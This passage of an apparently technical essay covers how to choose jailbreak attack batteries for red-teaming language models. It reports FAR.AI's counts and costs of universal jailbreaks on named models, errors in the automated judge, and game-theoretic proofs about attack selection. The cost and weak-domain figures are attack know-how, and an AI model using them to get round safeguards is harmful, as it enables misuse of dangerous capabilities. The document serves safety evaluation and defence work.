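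| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Average cost per find, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | No finds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | No finds |

These totals count each variant once if it was universal in at least one domain. Per variant, the expert did 12 times as well as chance on Grok 4.5 and 26 times as well on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

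The average cost is the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for someone who tries variants in random order, screens each on eight requests, confirms the promising ones on about a hundred, and stops at the first success. That cost was between $102 and $206 on Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology on either model, so the estimate there is only a statistical lower bound of about $14,000.

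The two measures rank the models in the same order but rank the domains differently. On Grok 4.5, cyber is the cheapest domain by average cost, at $24, but by the other measure it is the most expensive of the four domains with finds, at $206. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain. The technical results don't support this, because neither search found a universal jailbreak for that model in biology.

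Part of the difference between the measures comes from near-duplicates. To allow for them, Timm and colleagues compare each pair of variants by dividing the number of primitives they share by the number that appear in either, after removing any primitive common to the whole pool. If $m$ equally successful variants all have the same overlap $\rho$ with one another, the effective number of distinct ones is

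$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

Ten variants with an overlap of 0.6 count as about 1.6 distinct attacks. By this formula, the expert's 385 successes on Grok 4.5 represent far fewer distinct weaknesses. But the formula measures overlap in ingredients, and two variants with similar ingredients can still succeed on different systems.

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with its results. It requires that no known or easily found attack built from these primitives can reliably get usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Version 1.0 covers only static attacks. To meet the standard, Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence: filters on inputs and outputs, monitors that read the model's reasoning and internal activity, and training the model to prioritise a developer's instructions over a user's. They also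 recommend testing combinations of attacks. A model that fails the standard is vulnerable to methods that competitors already block. Passing doesn't show that a model is secure, and FAR.AI withheld some attacks.

The figures are for models that FAR.AI tested in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026, and newer models have since been released. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which takes its attacks from public red-teaming competitions, added GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon in November. It puts the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. These rates are not directly comparable with FAR.AI's counts, because the attacks and the measure of success are different.

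### Does a small random sample find the weak points?

Timm and colleagues compared the two searches on the two models that broke. For each of the ten combinations of model and domain, they calculated the average success rate of the random variants and of the expert's variants. The rank correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. They conclude that the expert improved attacks on weak points that random search had already exposed.

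A tiny random sample was enough to find which domains were weak, which is useful for a team with a small budget, but it greatly understated how weak they were against an experienced attacker. The sample also showed which primitives helped. Because primitives are combined at random, a team can estimate what each one adds by comparing the variants with and without it. The five primitives that the expert favoured most all raised the success rate in the random sample, while five that the expert left out made little difference or lowered it.

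But the correlation rests on only two models, and a difference between them could produce much of it. If one model were weaker in every domain under both searches, its five domains would fill the top five places both times. The expected rank correlation would then be 0.76 even if the order of the domains within each model were pure chance. The expert and the random search also used the same 67 primitives and the same automated judge, so the result can't show whether attacks from outside the pool would find the same weak points.

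### Errors by the judge

Timm and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini, a small language model, to judge whether each response counted as a success. The model scored each response for compliance, relevance to the request, and how many harmful details from a list it contained. A response counted as a success only if it passed all three tests. Five members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 responses by hand. By their labels, the model had missed 23.6 percent of the successes and wrongly counted 2.3 percent of the failures as successes.

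These figures include corrections made after the first comparison, which gave error rates of 28.5 and 2.9 percent. Reviewers relabelled the 84 responses on which the judge and the human disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and changed 18 labels. They didn't recheck the responses on which the two agreed, so relabelling could only lower the error rates.

Misses this common matter when the bar is 75 percent. If an attack has a true success rate $t$ and the judge errs at the same rates on every attack, the measured rate is on average

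$$0.764\,t + 0.023\,(1 - t).$$

An attack that always works would score about 76 percent and only just qualify as universal. In biology, where the judge missed 33 percent of successes and wrongly flagged none, it would score about 67 percent and usually fail to qualify. The judge's error rates probably vary between attacks, since a strong attack tends to draw a fuller answer that is easier to recognise. Even so, the lack of universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

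The way FAR.AI drew the sample may also make the judge look better than it was. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, an earlier model, the sample contained roughly equal numbers of responses that the judge had labeled successes and failures. Of the 206 labeled failures, 58 (28 percent) were actually successes. Suppose the judge labels only 10 of every 100 responses successes, as it might with weak random variants, and 28 percent of the other 90 are actually successes. It then misses about 25 successes and catches about 10. The sample from the two better-defended models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, contained no true successes, so it can't be used to estimate how many the judge misses on such models.

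Timm and colleagues argue that the errors don't affect their comparison of models, and the miss rates for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3 are close, at 24.7 and 23.0 percent. But a team choosing a battery also needs the error rate for each attack, which Timm and colleagues don't report. If a judge often misses successes in encoded answers, for example, attacks that produce such answers will look weak and the team will leave them out.

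Another check is to change the judge. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) scored 79 models twice, once by searching for refusal phrases and once with a language model. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.87. A crude judge may therefore be good enough to put many models in rough order, but this result is only weak evidence about whether it would put attacks in the right order.

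### What an eight-request screen drops

Screening saves a great deal of money. Without it, the estimated cost to find one universal jailbreak on Gemini 3.1 Pro rises from $393 to $3,300, taking the median domain. The price is that some good attacks fail by bad luck. If the requests are a random sample, the binomial distribution gives the chance that an attack succeeds on fewer than four of eight:

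| Success rate as the judge measures it | Chance that the screen drops the attack |
|---|---|
| 75% | 3% |
| 58% | 21% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 20% | 94% |
| 5% | More than 99.9% |

The second row applies to an attack whose true rate is 75 percent but whose measured rate is 58 percent because of the judge's average errors.

Losing a few variants does little harm when a model has hundreds of universal jailbreaks, but on a well-defended model the screen discards most of the information a tester would want. An attack that gets help with one dangerous request in five is a serious problem, and the screen drops it 94 percent of the time. The count of universal jailbreaks can be zero whether the best variant succeeds on 2 percent of requests or on 60 percent. A team that wants to measure how far the best variant falls short of universal should use a lower threshold and more requests. It can also test a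 random sample of the dropped variants in full to see how much the screen misses.

Small samples also overstate the success rates of the top-scoring attacks. If 1,000 attacks each have a true success rate of 5 percent and a team tries each on 40 requests, the highest-scoring attack will typically succeed on seven or eight by chance, a measured rate of nearly 20 percent. A team can correct for this by retesting the top attacks on new requests, as FAR.AI did in its second stage. FAR.AI's final stage reused the 32 requests per domain from the earlier stages along with 40 new ones, so a little of this bias may remain.

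### Filling in the payoff matrix

As a table with one row for each combination of model and domain, FAR.AI's test has 20 rows and 1,500 columns. Most of its 30,000 cells are based on only eight requests each. Smaller tables exist for defences. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) cites one study of 19 attacks against 9 defences and another of 9 attacks against 9 defences. Neither study found a defence that was best against every attack, so a team using such a table still has to choose among the defences.

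A column can also stand for a family of variants, in which case a single number leaves out a lot of information. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that testers should report the rate for each variant, the best and mean rates, and the union coverage, which is the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds. Union coverage matters when an attacker can keep trying variants. Three variants that each succeed on 30 of 100 requests have a union coverage of 30 percent if they succeed on the same requests and 90 percent if they succeed on entirely different ones.

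A team can leave many cells unmeasured if it only needs the equilibrium. A standard result is that if every estimate in a table is within $\tau$ of the truth, then at an equilibrium of the estimated game neither player can gain more than $2\tau$ in the true game by changing strategy. The guarantee no longer holds if even one cell's error exceeds $\tau$. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) proves a sharper version in which each error is weighted by how often the opponent plays the strategy concerned.

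It is therefore enough to measure every attack on the defences in the equilibrium's support, and every defence against the attacks in it. With $n_D$ defences and $n_A$ attacks, of which the equilibrium uses $s_D$ and $s_A$, the number of cells is

$$n_D s_A + n_A s_D - s_D s_A.$$

For 20 defences and 1,500 attacks, with three of each in the support, this is 4,551 of the 30,000 cells.

The support isn't known in advance, so Lanier and colleagues work toward it in steps. They train a model on the cells measured so far and use it to predict the rest. They then solve many plausible versions of the table to see which strategies the equilibria use. They give an unmeasured cell a high score if both players often use its strategies and its prediction is uncertain. They measure the highest-scoring cell and repeat. Occasionally they measure a random cell instead, because the model can predict similar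 results for two attacks that perform very differently.

This method found the least exploitable equilibria at the smallest budgets in two simulations of network defence, one with AI agents as targets. It suits a team building a defence from its pool, but it is a poor way to measure a finished system because the equilibrium may never use the strongest attack.

Earlier rows of the table can help predict the row for a new model. Helm and colleagues gave a new model a few attack prompts, compared its answers with those of previously tested models, and combined the success rates of the most similar models with the new model's own results. With fifty prompts, about 2 percent of the full set, they could identify the most vulnerable quarter of models with high accuracy. With five prompts, the best version of the method was off by an average of 11 percentage points. That error is too large for a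 system on which attacks succeed a few percent of the time. The method is also limited because it predicts the average success rate over all the prompts, whereas the shortfall depends on the strongest attack.

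## Why choosing the best set is NP-hard, and how much that matters

Suppose a team has measured every attack in its pool on every system it cares about, and now only has to compute which attacks to keep. With six systems and three attacks, anyone can do this by eye. In the table below, each attack succeeds on 90 percent of requests to the systems it works on and 5 percent of requests to the others.

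| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System 1** | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **System 2** | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| **System 3** | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| **System 4** | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **System 5** | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| **System 6** | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

If the team can run only two attacks, it should choose A and B, which together break all six systems and leave a worst shortfall of 0. A and C miss the weakness of system 6, and B and C miss that of system 1, so each of those pairs has a worst shortfall of 0.85. C works on more systems than A or B does, but it isn't in the best pair.

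### Measuring many systems

This table is a set cover problem in another form, and any set cover problem can be written as a table like it. Each element becomes a system, and each subset becomes an attack that works on exactly the systems in it. A battery of $k$ attacks then has a worst shortfall of 0 if its subsets cover every element, and 0.85 if they don't. A quick method for finding the best battery would therefore solve set cover quickly, so choosing a battery to measure a family of systems is NP-hard. Minimising the average shortfall is NP-hard for the same reason, since the average shortfall is 0 only when the worst shortfall is 0.

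Finding a set whose worst shortfall is nearly optimal is just as hard. In these tables the worst shortfall is either 0 or 0.85, so a method that always came within 0.8 of the optimum would solve set cover. But a team can run more than $k$ attacks, or accept a good average instead of a good worst case, and greedy selection has a guarantee for both.

A team testing one known system needs only the strongest attack if it scores attacks one at a time. The difficulty returns if the team counts a request as lost when any attack in the set gets the system to answer it. The requests are then the elements to be covered, and each attack covers the requests on which it works. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, studied this version for image classifiers, with images in place of requests. They chose which attacks to run and how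 many steps to give each, within a limit on total steps, and noted that maximising the share of images fooled is already NP-hard.

### Building a defence

Theorem 5 of Drabent and colleagues is the relevant result for a team that builds a defence from its battery. If the attacker has $n$ pure strategies and $k$ is less than $n$, it is NP-hard to decide whether some portfolio of size $k$ has an exploitability below $1/(2n)$. Finding the best portfolio of size $k$ is therefore also NP-hard.

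The proof uses a game from *Nash and Correlated Equilibria* (Gilboa and Zemel, 1989). Gilboa and Zemel proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium in which neither player uses more than $k$ strategies, even for zero-sum games. Drabent and colleagues reverse the players' roles, which turns the subsets into attacks.

Take a set cover problem with $r$ subsets. The attacker has one attack for each subset, and also a sure attack that earns $1/(2r)$ against every defence. The defender has one defence for each element, and also a spare. A subset's attack earns 1 against the elements in the subset, 0 against other elements and $1/k$ against the spare. For the six elements and three subsets above, with $k = 2$, the attacker's gains are:

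| | A | B | C | Sure attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defence 1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| **Defences 2 and 3** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/6 |
| **Defences 4 and 5** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| **Defence 6** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| **Spare defence** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

Suppose some $k$ subsets cover every element. An attacker who picks among the corresponding $k$ attacks with equal probability earns at least $1/k$ against each element's defence and exactly $1/k$ against the spare. The defender can hold any attacker to $1/k$ by always using the spare. The game value is therefore $1/k$, and an attacker limited to these $k$ attacks can still achieve it.

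Now suppose a set of $k$ attacks leaves some element uncovered. If the defender uses that element's defence, an attacker confined to the set gets at most $1/(2r)$, which comes from the sure attack if the set contains it. An unrestricted attacker who picks evenly among all $r$ subsets gets at least $1/r$ against every defence, so the confined attacker gets at least $1/(2r)$ less. A quick test of whether $k$ attacks can preserve the game value would therefore solve set cover quickly too.

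Drabent and colleagues sketch a proof along these lines, with $n$ for the number of attacks. The argument bounds the value that an attacker loses by keeping to the portfolio. But exploitability depends on which defence the defender picks, and the sketch doesn't say how the defender breaks ties. In the example, A and B cover all six elements, and always using the spare is an equilibrium strategy against them. An even split between defences 2 and 5 is another, since A and B each still succeed half the time. C beats both defences, so the exploitability of the split is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. On the pessimistic assumption, A and B therefore have high exploitability even though they are a perfect cover.

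The optimistic assumption can cause the opposite error. If $k = 1$, a portfolio that contains only the sure attack leaves the defender indifferent among all its defences, including the best ones. The portfolio's optimistic exploitability is therefore 0, even when no single subset covers everything.

A small change to the game gives a proof that works however the defender breaks ties. The new game drops the sure attack and the spare defence, leaving $n$ attacks, one for each subset, and adds a safe defence against which every attack earns $1/(2n)$. The value of this game is $1/(2n)$, because the defender can always use the safe defence, and an attacker who picks each of the $n$ attacks with equal probability never earns less.

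If the portfolio covers every element, an attacker who picks from it uniformly at random earns at least $1/k$ against each element's defence. That is more than $1/(2n)$, so the defender's only equilibrium strategy is to always use the safe defence, which makes the exploitability 0.

If the portfolio leaves elements uncovered, the defences for those elements never lose to it, so the defender prefers them to the safe defence, which always loses a little. No matter how the defender mixes them, some attack outside the portfolio earns at least $1/n$, so the exploitability is at least $1/n - 1/(2n) = 1/(2n)$. A portfolio of size $k$ with an exploitability below $1/(2n)$ therefore exists exactly when $k$ subsets cover everything, as Theorem 5 requires.

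### What the proofs leave open

An NP-hard problem is certain to be slow to solve in the worst case only if P ≠ NP, the conjecture that finding an answer is sometimes much harder than checking one. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of this conjecture. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, researchers had considered VP ≠ VNP a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. P ≠ NP itself remains open. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report talk of unpublished AI discoveries, but that gives a team no method it can use.

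Even if P ≠ NP, typical instances might be easy to solve, or approximate answers easy to find, as Gilboa and Zemel noted about their own results. The threshold in Theorem 5 is also very small. With 70 attacks, it is 1/140, or about 0.7 percentage points of success rate. A success rate of 15 percent measured on 200 requests has a standard error of 2.5 points, so few teams could detect differences this small. As stated, the theorem doesn't exclude a quick method that always finds a portfolio within five points of the best.

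On the pessimistic assumption, however, the modified game does rule out a reasonable polynomial-time approximation if P ≠ NP. When an element is uncovered, a pessimistic defender uses only that element's defence, and the attack that beats it always succeeds. The best exploitability is then either 0 or $1 - 1/(2n)$, and any reasonable approximation would distinguish the two. Such games require defences that stop every attack in the battery but fail completely against some attack outside it. A filter that a team has tuned until it stops every attack in the battery may come close to this.

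The proof also applies only to portfolios whose members are single attacks, not mixed strategies. In the modified game, one mixed strategy that picks each of the $n$ attacks with equal probability makes the defender choose the safe defence, whether or not a small cover exists.

### When exact search is feasible

There are 12,103,014 ways to choose 5 attacks from a pool of 70. If the goal is measurement and the table is complete, scoring one choice takes a few comparisons per system, so an ordinary computer can try every choice in minutes. Integer programming software can handle larger pools because it rules out groups of choices without scoring each one.

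*CAGE* (2026), a study of methods for selecting items by what they cover, used an exact solver on a problem with 1,115 elements. The solver confirmed that the solutions at two budgets were optimal, but both covered every element, so no solution could have covered more. At smaller budgets, where a team has to leave something out, there was still room for improvement.

Searching for the least exploitable portfolio takes longer because the program has to solve a smaller game for every candidate portfolio. Drabent and colleagues tried this on Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and a single round of betting. The second player has two choices in each of six situations, which gives 64 pure strategies and 41,664 portfolios of size three. With 32 processor cores reserved for each experiment, the brute-force search took more than 15 hours, or over a second per portfolio. At that speed, checking the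 12 million choices from a pool of 70 would take about six months.

Better software could reduce this. Drabent and colleagues find the worst equilibrium with a mixed-integer program, which is NP-hard to solve in general. Solving one ordinary linear program for each attack would give the same answer, because the defender's equilibrium strategies in the smaller game satisfy linear constraints. The number of portfolios would still grow just as fast.

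Choosing a set takes the most work when a team has to build and test a real defence for each choice of attacks. In *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) used examples of the chosen attacks as training data for a model, or put them in its prompt, then tested the result on held-back attacks. Ten categories of attack give 45 pairs, 210 sets of four and 1,024 subsets in all. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, they measured 300 of these subsets and trained a second model to predict the results for the rest. In a simulation with 20 attacks, they used a formula instead of building defences and scored all of the roughly one million subsets.

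The choice of attacks made a large difference. For another small model, Ministral-3-8B, Zhou and colleagues scored each defence from 0 to 1, mostly on resisting held-back attacks and partly on answering harmless requests. The defence built from the best set of four attacks they found scored 0.94, while those built from five random sets of four averaged 0.53. A team in this position is limited mainly by how many defences it can build, even with only ten attacks to choose from.

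When each attack can also run for a different length of time, the number of options grows further. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, divided a fixed number of queries among attacks on image classifiers. They ruled out exhaustive search because the number of possible divisions grows exponentially with the number of attacks in the pool. With a budget of 4,000 queries, and for one common measure of how much an attack changes a picture, their set did at least as well as AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on 12 of 13 defences they had not used to build it. A team can therefore match or improve on a standard set without finding the best one.

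### When the table is incomplete

All of these searches need a completed table. For a pool like that of Timm and colleagues, with more than $10^8$ variants, filling in the table is a greater obstacle than searching it. Their first screen uses eight requests in each of five domains. Running just that screen on every variant against four models would take at least 16 billion conversations, which would be needed even if the best set could then be found quickly.

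Attacks that nobody has listed have no column in the table. Suppose the team with six systems had never heard of attack B. A and C would break systems 1 to 5, and system 6 would appear to resist every attack, because its highest measured rate would be 0.05. An exact solver would correctly return A and C as the best battery the pool allows, with no shortfall relative to the pool, but the actual shortfall on system 6 would be 0.85.

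If the team has a complete table for 70 attacks and wants to measure systems, it can find the exact best set and spend the rest of its time looking for new attacks. If most of the table's entries are guesses, the exact best set for that table may be no better than a rough choice, so a longer search may not be worth the effort.

### How one change can shrink the portfolio

A team might hope that a battery size that was adequate for one set of defences would also suffice for a similar set. Theorem 13 of Drabent and colleagues gives a reason for caution. It starts from the minus-identity game, where a pessimistic defender needs a portfolio of all 100 single attacks, and adds one defence and one attack:

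| Defender's payoff | Old attack with the same number | Any other old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each old defence** | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **New defence** | No such attack | 0 | 1 |

A portfolio that contains only the new attack now has an exploitability of 0, so the required portfolio has dropped from 100 attacks to one. Against that attack, the new defence earns 1 and every old defence earns 0, so the defender picks the new defence. Because the new defence never loses, it guarantees the defender the value of the enlarged game, which is 0.

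The change adds a strategy for each player to the matrix, though Drabent and colleagues describe it as adding only one, and both are necessary. Without the new attack, the new defence ties with every old defence that never loses to an attack in the portfolio, and a pessimistic defender picks an old one. Without the new defence, all the old defences tie against the new attack, and the defender again may pick one that some other attack always beats.

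The new attack never beats any defence, so a team that ranked attacks by success rate would discard it. Yet it makes a perfect portfolio, because the results against it identify the one safe defence. It is useless for measurement, since its shortfall is 1 on every defence, old or new.

The battery needed for measurement can change just as abruptly. If a fourth attack worked on all six systems in the table, the smallest adequate battery would shrink from two attacks to one. If the table instead gained a seventh system that only a new attack could break, the battery would grow from two to three. A team should therefore work out the battery again whenever it adds a new type of filter or model to the systems it tests.

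## Shortcuts for choosing attacks, and how they fail

A team that can't score every possible battery needs a quick rule for choosing a reasonable one. It could keep the attacks that an equilibrium uses, build a set with double oracle, add the best remaining attack until the battery is full, or take the attacks with the highest average success. All four rules work well on many tables, but each can also produce a very poor battery.

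### The attacks an equilibrium uses

An equilibrium identifies the attacks that a perfect attacker would use. There are often only a few, so its support looks like a ready-made battery, and linear programming can find it even when the table is far too large for an exact search. Theorem 7 of Drabent and colleagues gives a game in which no other battery is as bad as this one. The table shows it as success rates, with a small constant in their matrix set to 0.02:

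| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defence 1** | 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| **Defence 2** | 0.98 | 0 | 0.50 |
| **Defence 3** | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The defender's best plan is to use defences 1 and 2 half the time each. A and B then each succeed 49 percent of the time and C succeeds 50 percent, so the value of the game is a 50 percent success rate. The attacker's only equilibrium strategy is to use C every time, because any use of A or B would lower the average success rate against this plan below 50 percent.

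The support therefore contains only C. But C succeeds half the time against every defence, so a team that tests only with C has no reason to prefer one defence to another. If the team picks defence 3, A and B succeed every time, and the exploitability is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, which is half the payoff range.

Attacks A and B make a perfect battery, although the equilibrium never uses them. A team that prepares for both splits evenly between defences 1 and 2, which gives an exploitability of 0. No single attack does as well. For example, a team that prepares only for A chooses defence 1, which B beats 98 percent of the time, so the exploitability is 0.48. As Drabent and colleagues point out in Observation 8, the size of the equilibrium's support therefore doesn't even show how many attacks the battery needs.

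The harm from using C as the battery depends on how the team breaks the tie among the defences. If the team happens to pick the even split between defences 1 and 2, it loses nothing. If it spreads its choice evenly over all three, the exploitability is 0.16. But an even spread does not protect the team if the list contains many similar defences. With 98 copies of defence 3, the exploitability is 0.49.

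Theorem 6 uses the same game with the constant set to 0. The attacker then has many equilibrium strategies, including some that use A and B, so the team could avoid the problem by picking one of those. The team can't do this in Theorem 7, because the attacker has only one equilibrium strategy.

The failure in this game depends on the defender still having several equilibrium strategies. If each player has exactly one, the attacker's support is a perfect battery. By a standard result, every attack outside the support does strictly worse than the game value against the defender's equilibrium strategy $x^*$. Suppose another strategy $x'$ did equally well against the battery. The defender could then move a little probability from $x^*$ towards $x'$. Attacks in the battery would stay at or below the game value, and so would the others, because they started strictly below it. The resulting mix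 would be a second equilibrium strategy in the full game, which contradicts the assumption.

Exact ties are rare in measured tables, but the rule can fail without one. Suppose C succeeds on 49.9 percent of requests against defence 3 instead of 50. The game now has a single equilibrium, in which the attacker uses all three attacks, but A and B have a probability of only about one in a thousand each. A team that drops attacks with such small probabilities keeps only C. Defence 3 then has the best score by a tenth of a percentage point, even though A and B still succeed against it every time. With 200 requests, the standard error at this success rate is about 3.5 percentage points, so the team couldn't tell this table from the one with the tie.

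It is a warning sign when quite different defences score within measurement error of one another on the battery. The team should then test those defences against attacks that the equilibrium left out before choosing among them.

### Ratings that weight tests by an equilibrium

Some methods for comparing AI systems use an equilibrium to decide how much each test counts. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) introduced one called Nash averaging. It treats a table of systems and tests as a zero-sum game in which one player picks high-scoring systems and the other picks hard tests. A system's rating is its average score, with each test weighted by its equilibrium probability. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads probability most evenly.

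The main attraction of Nash averaging is that duplicates don't affect the ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with three players who beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. If someone adds a second copy of one player, a plain average rates one of the others above the rest. Nash averaging splits the copied player's weight of one third into two sixths, and all the ratings stay equal. This is useful for attack pools, which often contain many variants of one idea. A plain average over the cipher-heavy pool in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, for instance, would mostly measure resistance to ciphers. According to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), immunity to duplicates lets evaluators of language models include all their data without curating it first.

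The drawback is that every system in the equilibrium's support gets the same rating, because all the strategies a player uses in an equilibrium earn the same payoff. Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games, and several programs tied for first with the human. They concluded that the programs' apparent lead over people came from a collection of games that suited the programs. That may be true of Atari, but a tie for first doesn't help a team choose a defence. In the table above, all three defences would get the same rating, including the one that A and B always beat.

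A slight change in the results can also shift the weights sharply. In another three-player example from the same paper, it moves the equilibrium from an even split between two players to a single player. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the weights depend on which systems are in the table, so the method can't detect a difference between two tests if none of those systems responds to it. They also acknowledge that it takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to count some tests more than others. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the method may judge systems on just a few tasks when much more data is available.

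Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, adapted the idea to chatbots with a three-player game in which two players pick models and the third picks a prompt. They rated 17 models on 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts on which one top model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. After 250 additions, the model had dropped well down a conventional ranking based on average performance, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even after 500. The ratings depended largely on the small subset of prompts that separated the strongest models.

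In their game, the player who picks the prompt scores more when the two models' answers differ more in quality. Attack C would score nothing, because it gives the same result against every defence. For a team choosing between defences, this is a better goal than picking the hardest test. But an attack that beats every current defence would also score nothing, even though the team needs to know about it.

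### Double oracle

Double oracle starts with one defence and one attack. In each round it solves the small game between the strategies found so far, then searches the full game for each player's best response to the other's equilibrium strategy and adds those responses to the small game. It stops when neither player can gain from a strategy outside the small game. Every earlier round adds at least one new strategy, so the algorithm must stop if the full game has finitely many strategies.

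This approach suits AI testing because nobody has to fill in the whole table. It needs only a red team that can look for the strongest attack on the current defence and engineers who can look for the best defence against the current attacks, and most developers already employ both.

Drabent and colleagues warn in Observation 9 that double oracle may nevertheless stop at a bad portfolio. This can happen in the game with attacks A, B and C, if the team starts with defence 2 and attack C:

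1. The strongest attack on defence 2 is A, at 98 percent, so the method adds A. No defence does better than defence 2 against C.
2. The attacker switches to A. Defence 1 stops A completely, so the method adds defence 1.
3. With defences 1 and 2 against attacks A and C, one equilibrium is an even split between the defences, with the attacker always using C. No other attack does better than 50 percent against that split, and no other defence does better than 50 percent against C, so the method stops.

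The method has collected attacks A and C. If another team uses them as its battery and considers all three defences, it may settle on an even split between defences 1 and 3. A and C each succeed half the time against that mix, which is the best any defence can do against this battery. B, which the method never found, succeeds 99 percent of the time, so the exploitability is 0.49.

The defence that double oracle finds, the even split between defences 1 and 2, is optimal. Double oracle was designed to solve the game, and it does so when run until neither side can improve. The problem arises only when a team keeps the attacks, discards the defence found with them, and uses the attacks to choose a defence again. A team that can deploy the original defence should do so. The method offers no guarantee for a team that wants a reusable battery of attacks.

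Double oracle can also take far too long. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, proved this with a game in which two players each name a number. The player with the bigger number wins one point, or two points if it is bigger by exactly one. Both players should name the largest number allowed, but the best response to any smaller number is the next one up, so double oracle moves up by only one number at a time. With 20-digit binary numbers, there are about a million strategies, and double oracle needs at least 350,000 rounds on average from a random start. Yet the game's rules have a short description, whose length grows only in proportion to the number of digits. Attack pools can grow in the same way, since 20 optional ingredients also give about a million variants.

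Such cases seem rare. Zhang and Sandholm note that in practice double oracle tends to reach strong play within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games with far too many strategies to list. The number of rounds also can't exceed the number of strategies, so the worst case is harmless for a pool of 70 attacks and a handful of defences. The danger is greatest for a team that keeps making small changes to its attacks and defences, because each new attack may narrowly beat the latest defence without bringing the team much closer to the strongest one.

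Policy-space response oracles learn best responses by trial and error. Most choose what to respond to with a rule that uses only results among the strategies already found. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved that for any such rule and any number $N$, there is a game with $N$ strategies per player on which the rule either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. Some of these games have an equilibrium that uses a single strategy, and a rule with access to the full table of results could solve them in three rounds.

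Their own method trains responses to several different mixtures in each round, estimates how well each enlarged set would do against an unrestricted opponent, and keeps the best. This gave better sets than earlier versions on most of the benchmark games they tried. But they judge a set by how well its owner can play with it, which for an attacker's set corresponds to the value lost. Attack C alone loses no value, so it is a perfect set by this standard, even though it is the worst battery for building a defence.

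*Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) describes a version that adjusts its mixture gradually instead of solving each small game exactly. An earlier method of this kind resets all the weights to be equal whenever it adds a strategy. The 2026 method instead gives the new strategy the weight it would have accumulated if it had been available from the start. For example, if two existing strategies have weights 2 and 1 and the new one would have accumulated 3, their probabilities become 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 instead of 1/3 each.

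Wang and colleagues also split the remaining error into two parts. One comes from imperfect play with the strategies found so far, and the other from strategies the method hasn't found. Their guarantee covers only the first part. Measuring the second requires computing an exact best response over the full game. A program can do that in a small poker game, but when a red team finds no better attack, one may still exist.

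A team can check for a bad stopping point by running the method again from a different start. In the example, starting with defence 1 rather than defence 2 can produce B and C instead of A and C. When the runs produce different sets, the team should merge them. Here the merged set contains A, B and C, and its exploitability is 0.

### Adding one attack at a time

Greedy selection is simple and fits the way budgets grow. It is safe for measuring systems, but a team building a defence can end up worse off whichever attack it adds. Theorem 10 of Drabent and colleagues proves this with the following table of the defender's payoffs:

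| | Attack E | Attack F | Attack G | Attack H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defence 1** | −1 | 1 | −101 | −99 |
| **Defence 2** | 1 | −0.8 | −99 | −101 |

G and H are much more damaging than E and F, so a perfect attacker uses only those two. The defender's best reply is an even split, and the game value is −100.

Now suppose the battery is E and F, and let $p$ be the probability of defence 1. The defender earns $1 - 2p$ against E and $1.8p - 0.8$ against F. The best plan makes these payoffs equal, which gives $p = 9/19$, or about 0.47. H then reduces the defender's payoff to $-101 + 2p$, or about −100.05, so the exploitability is 1/19, or about 0.05.

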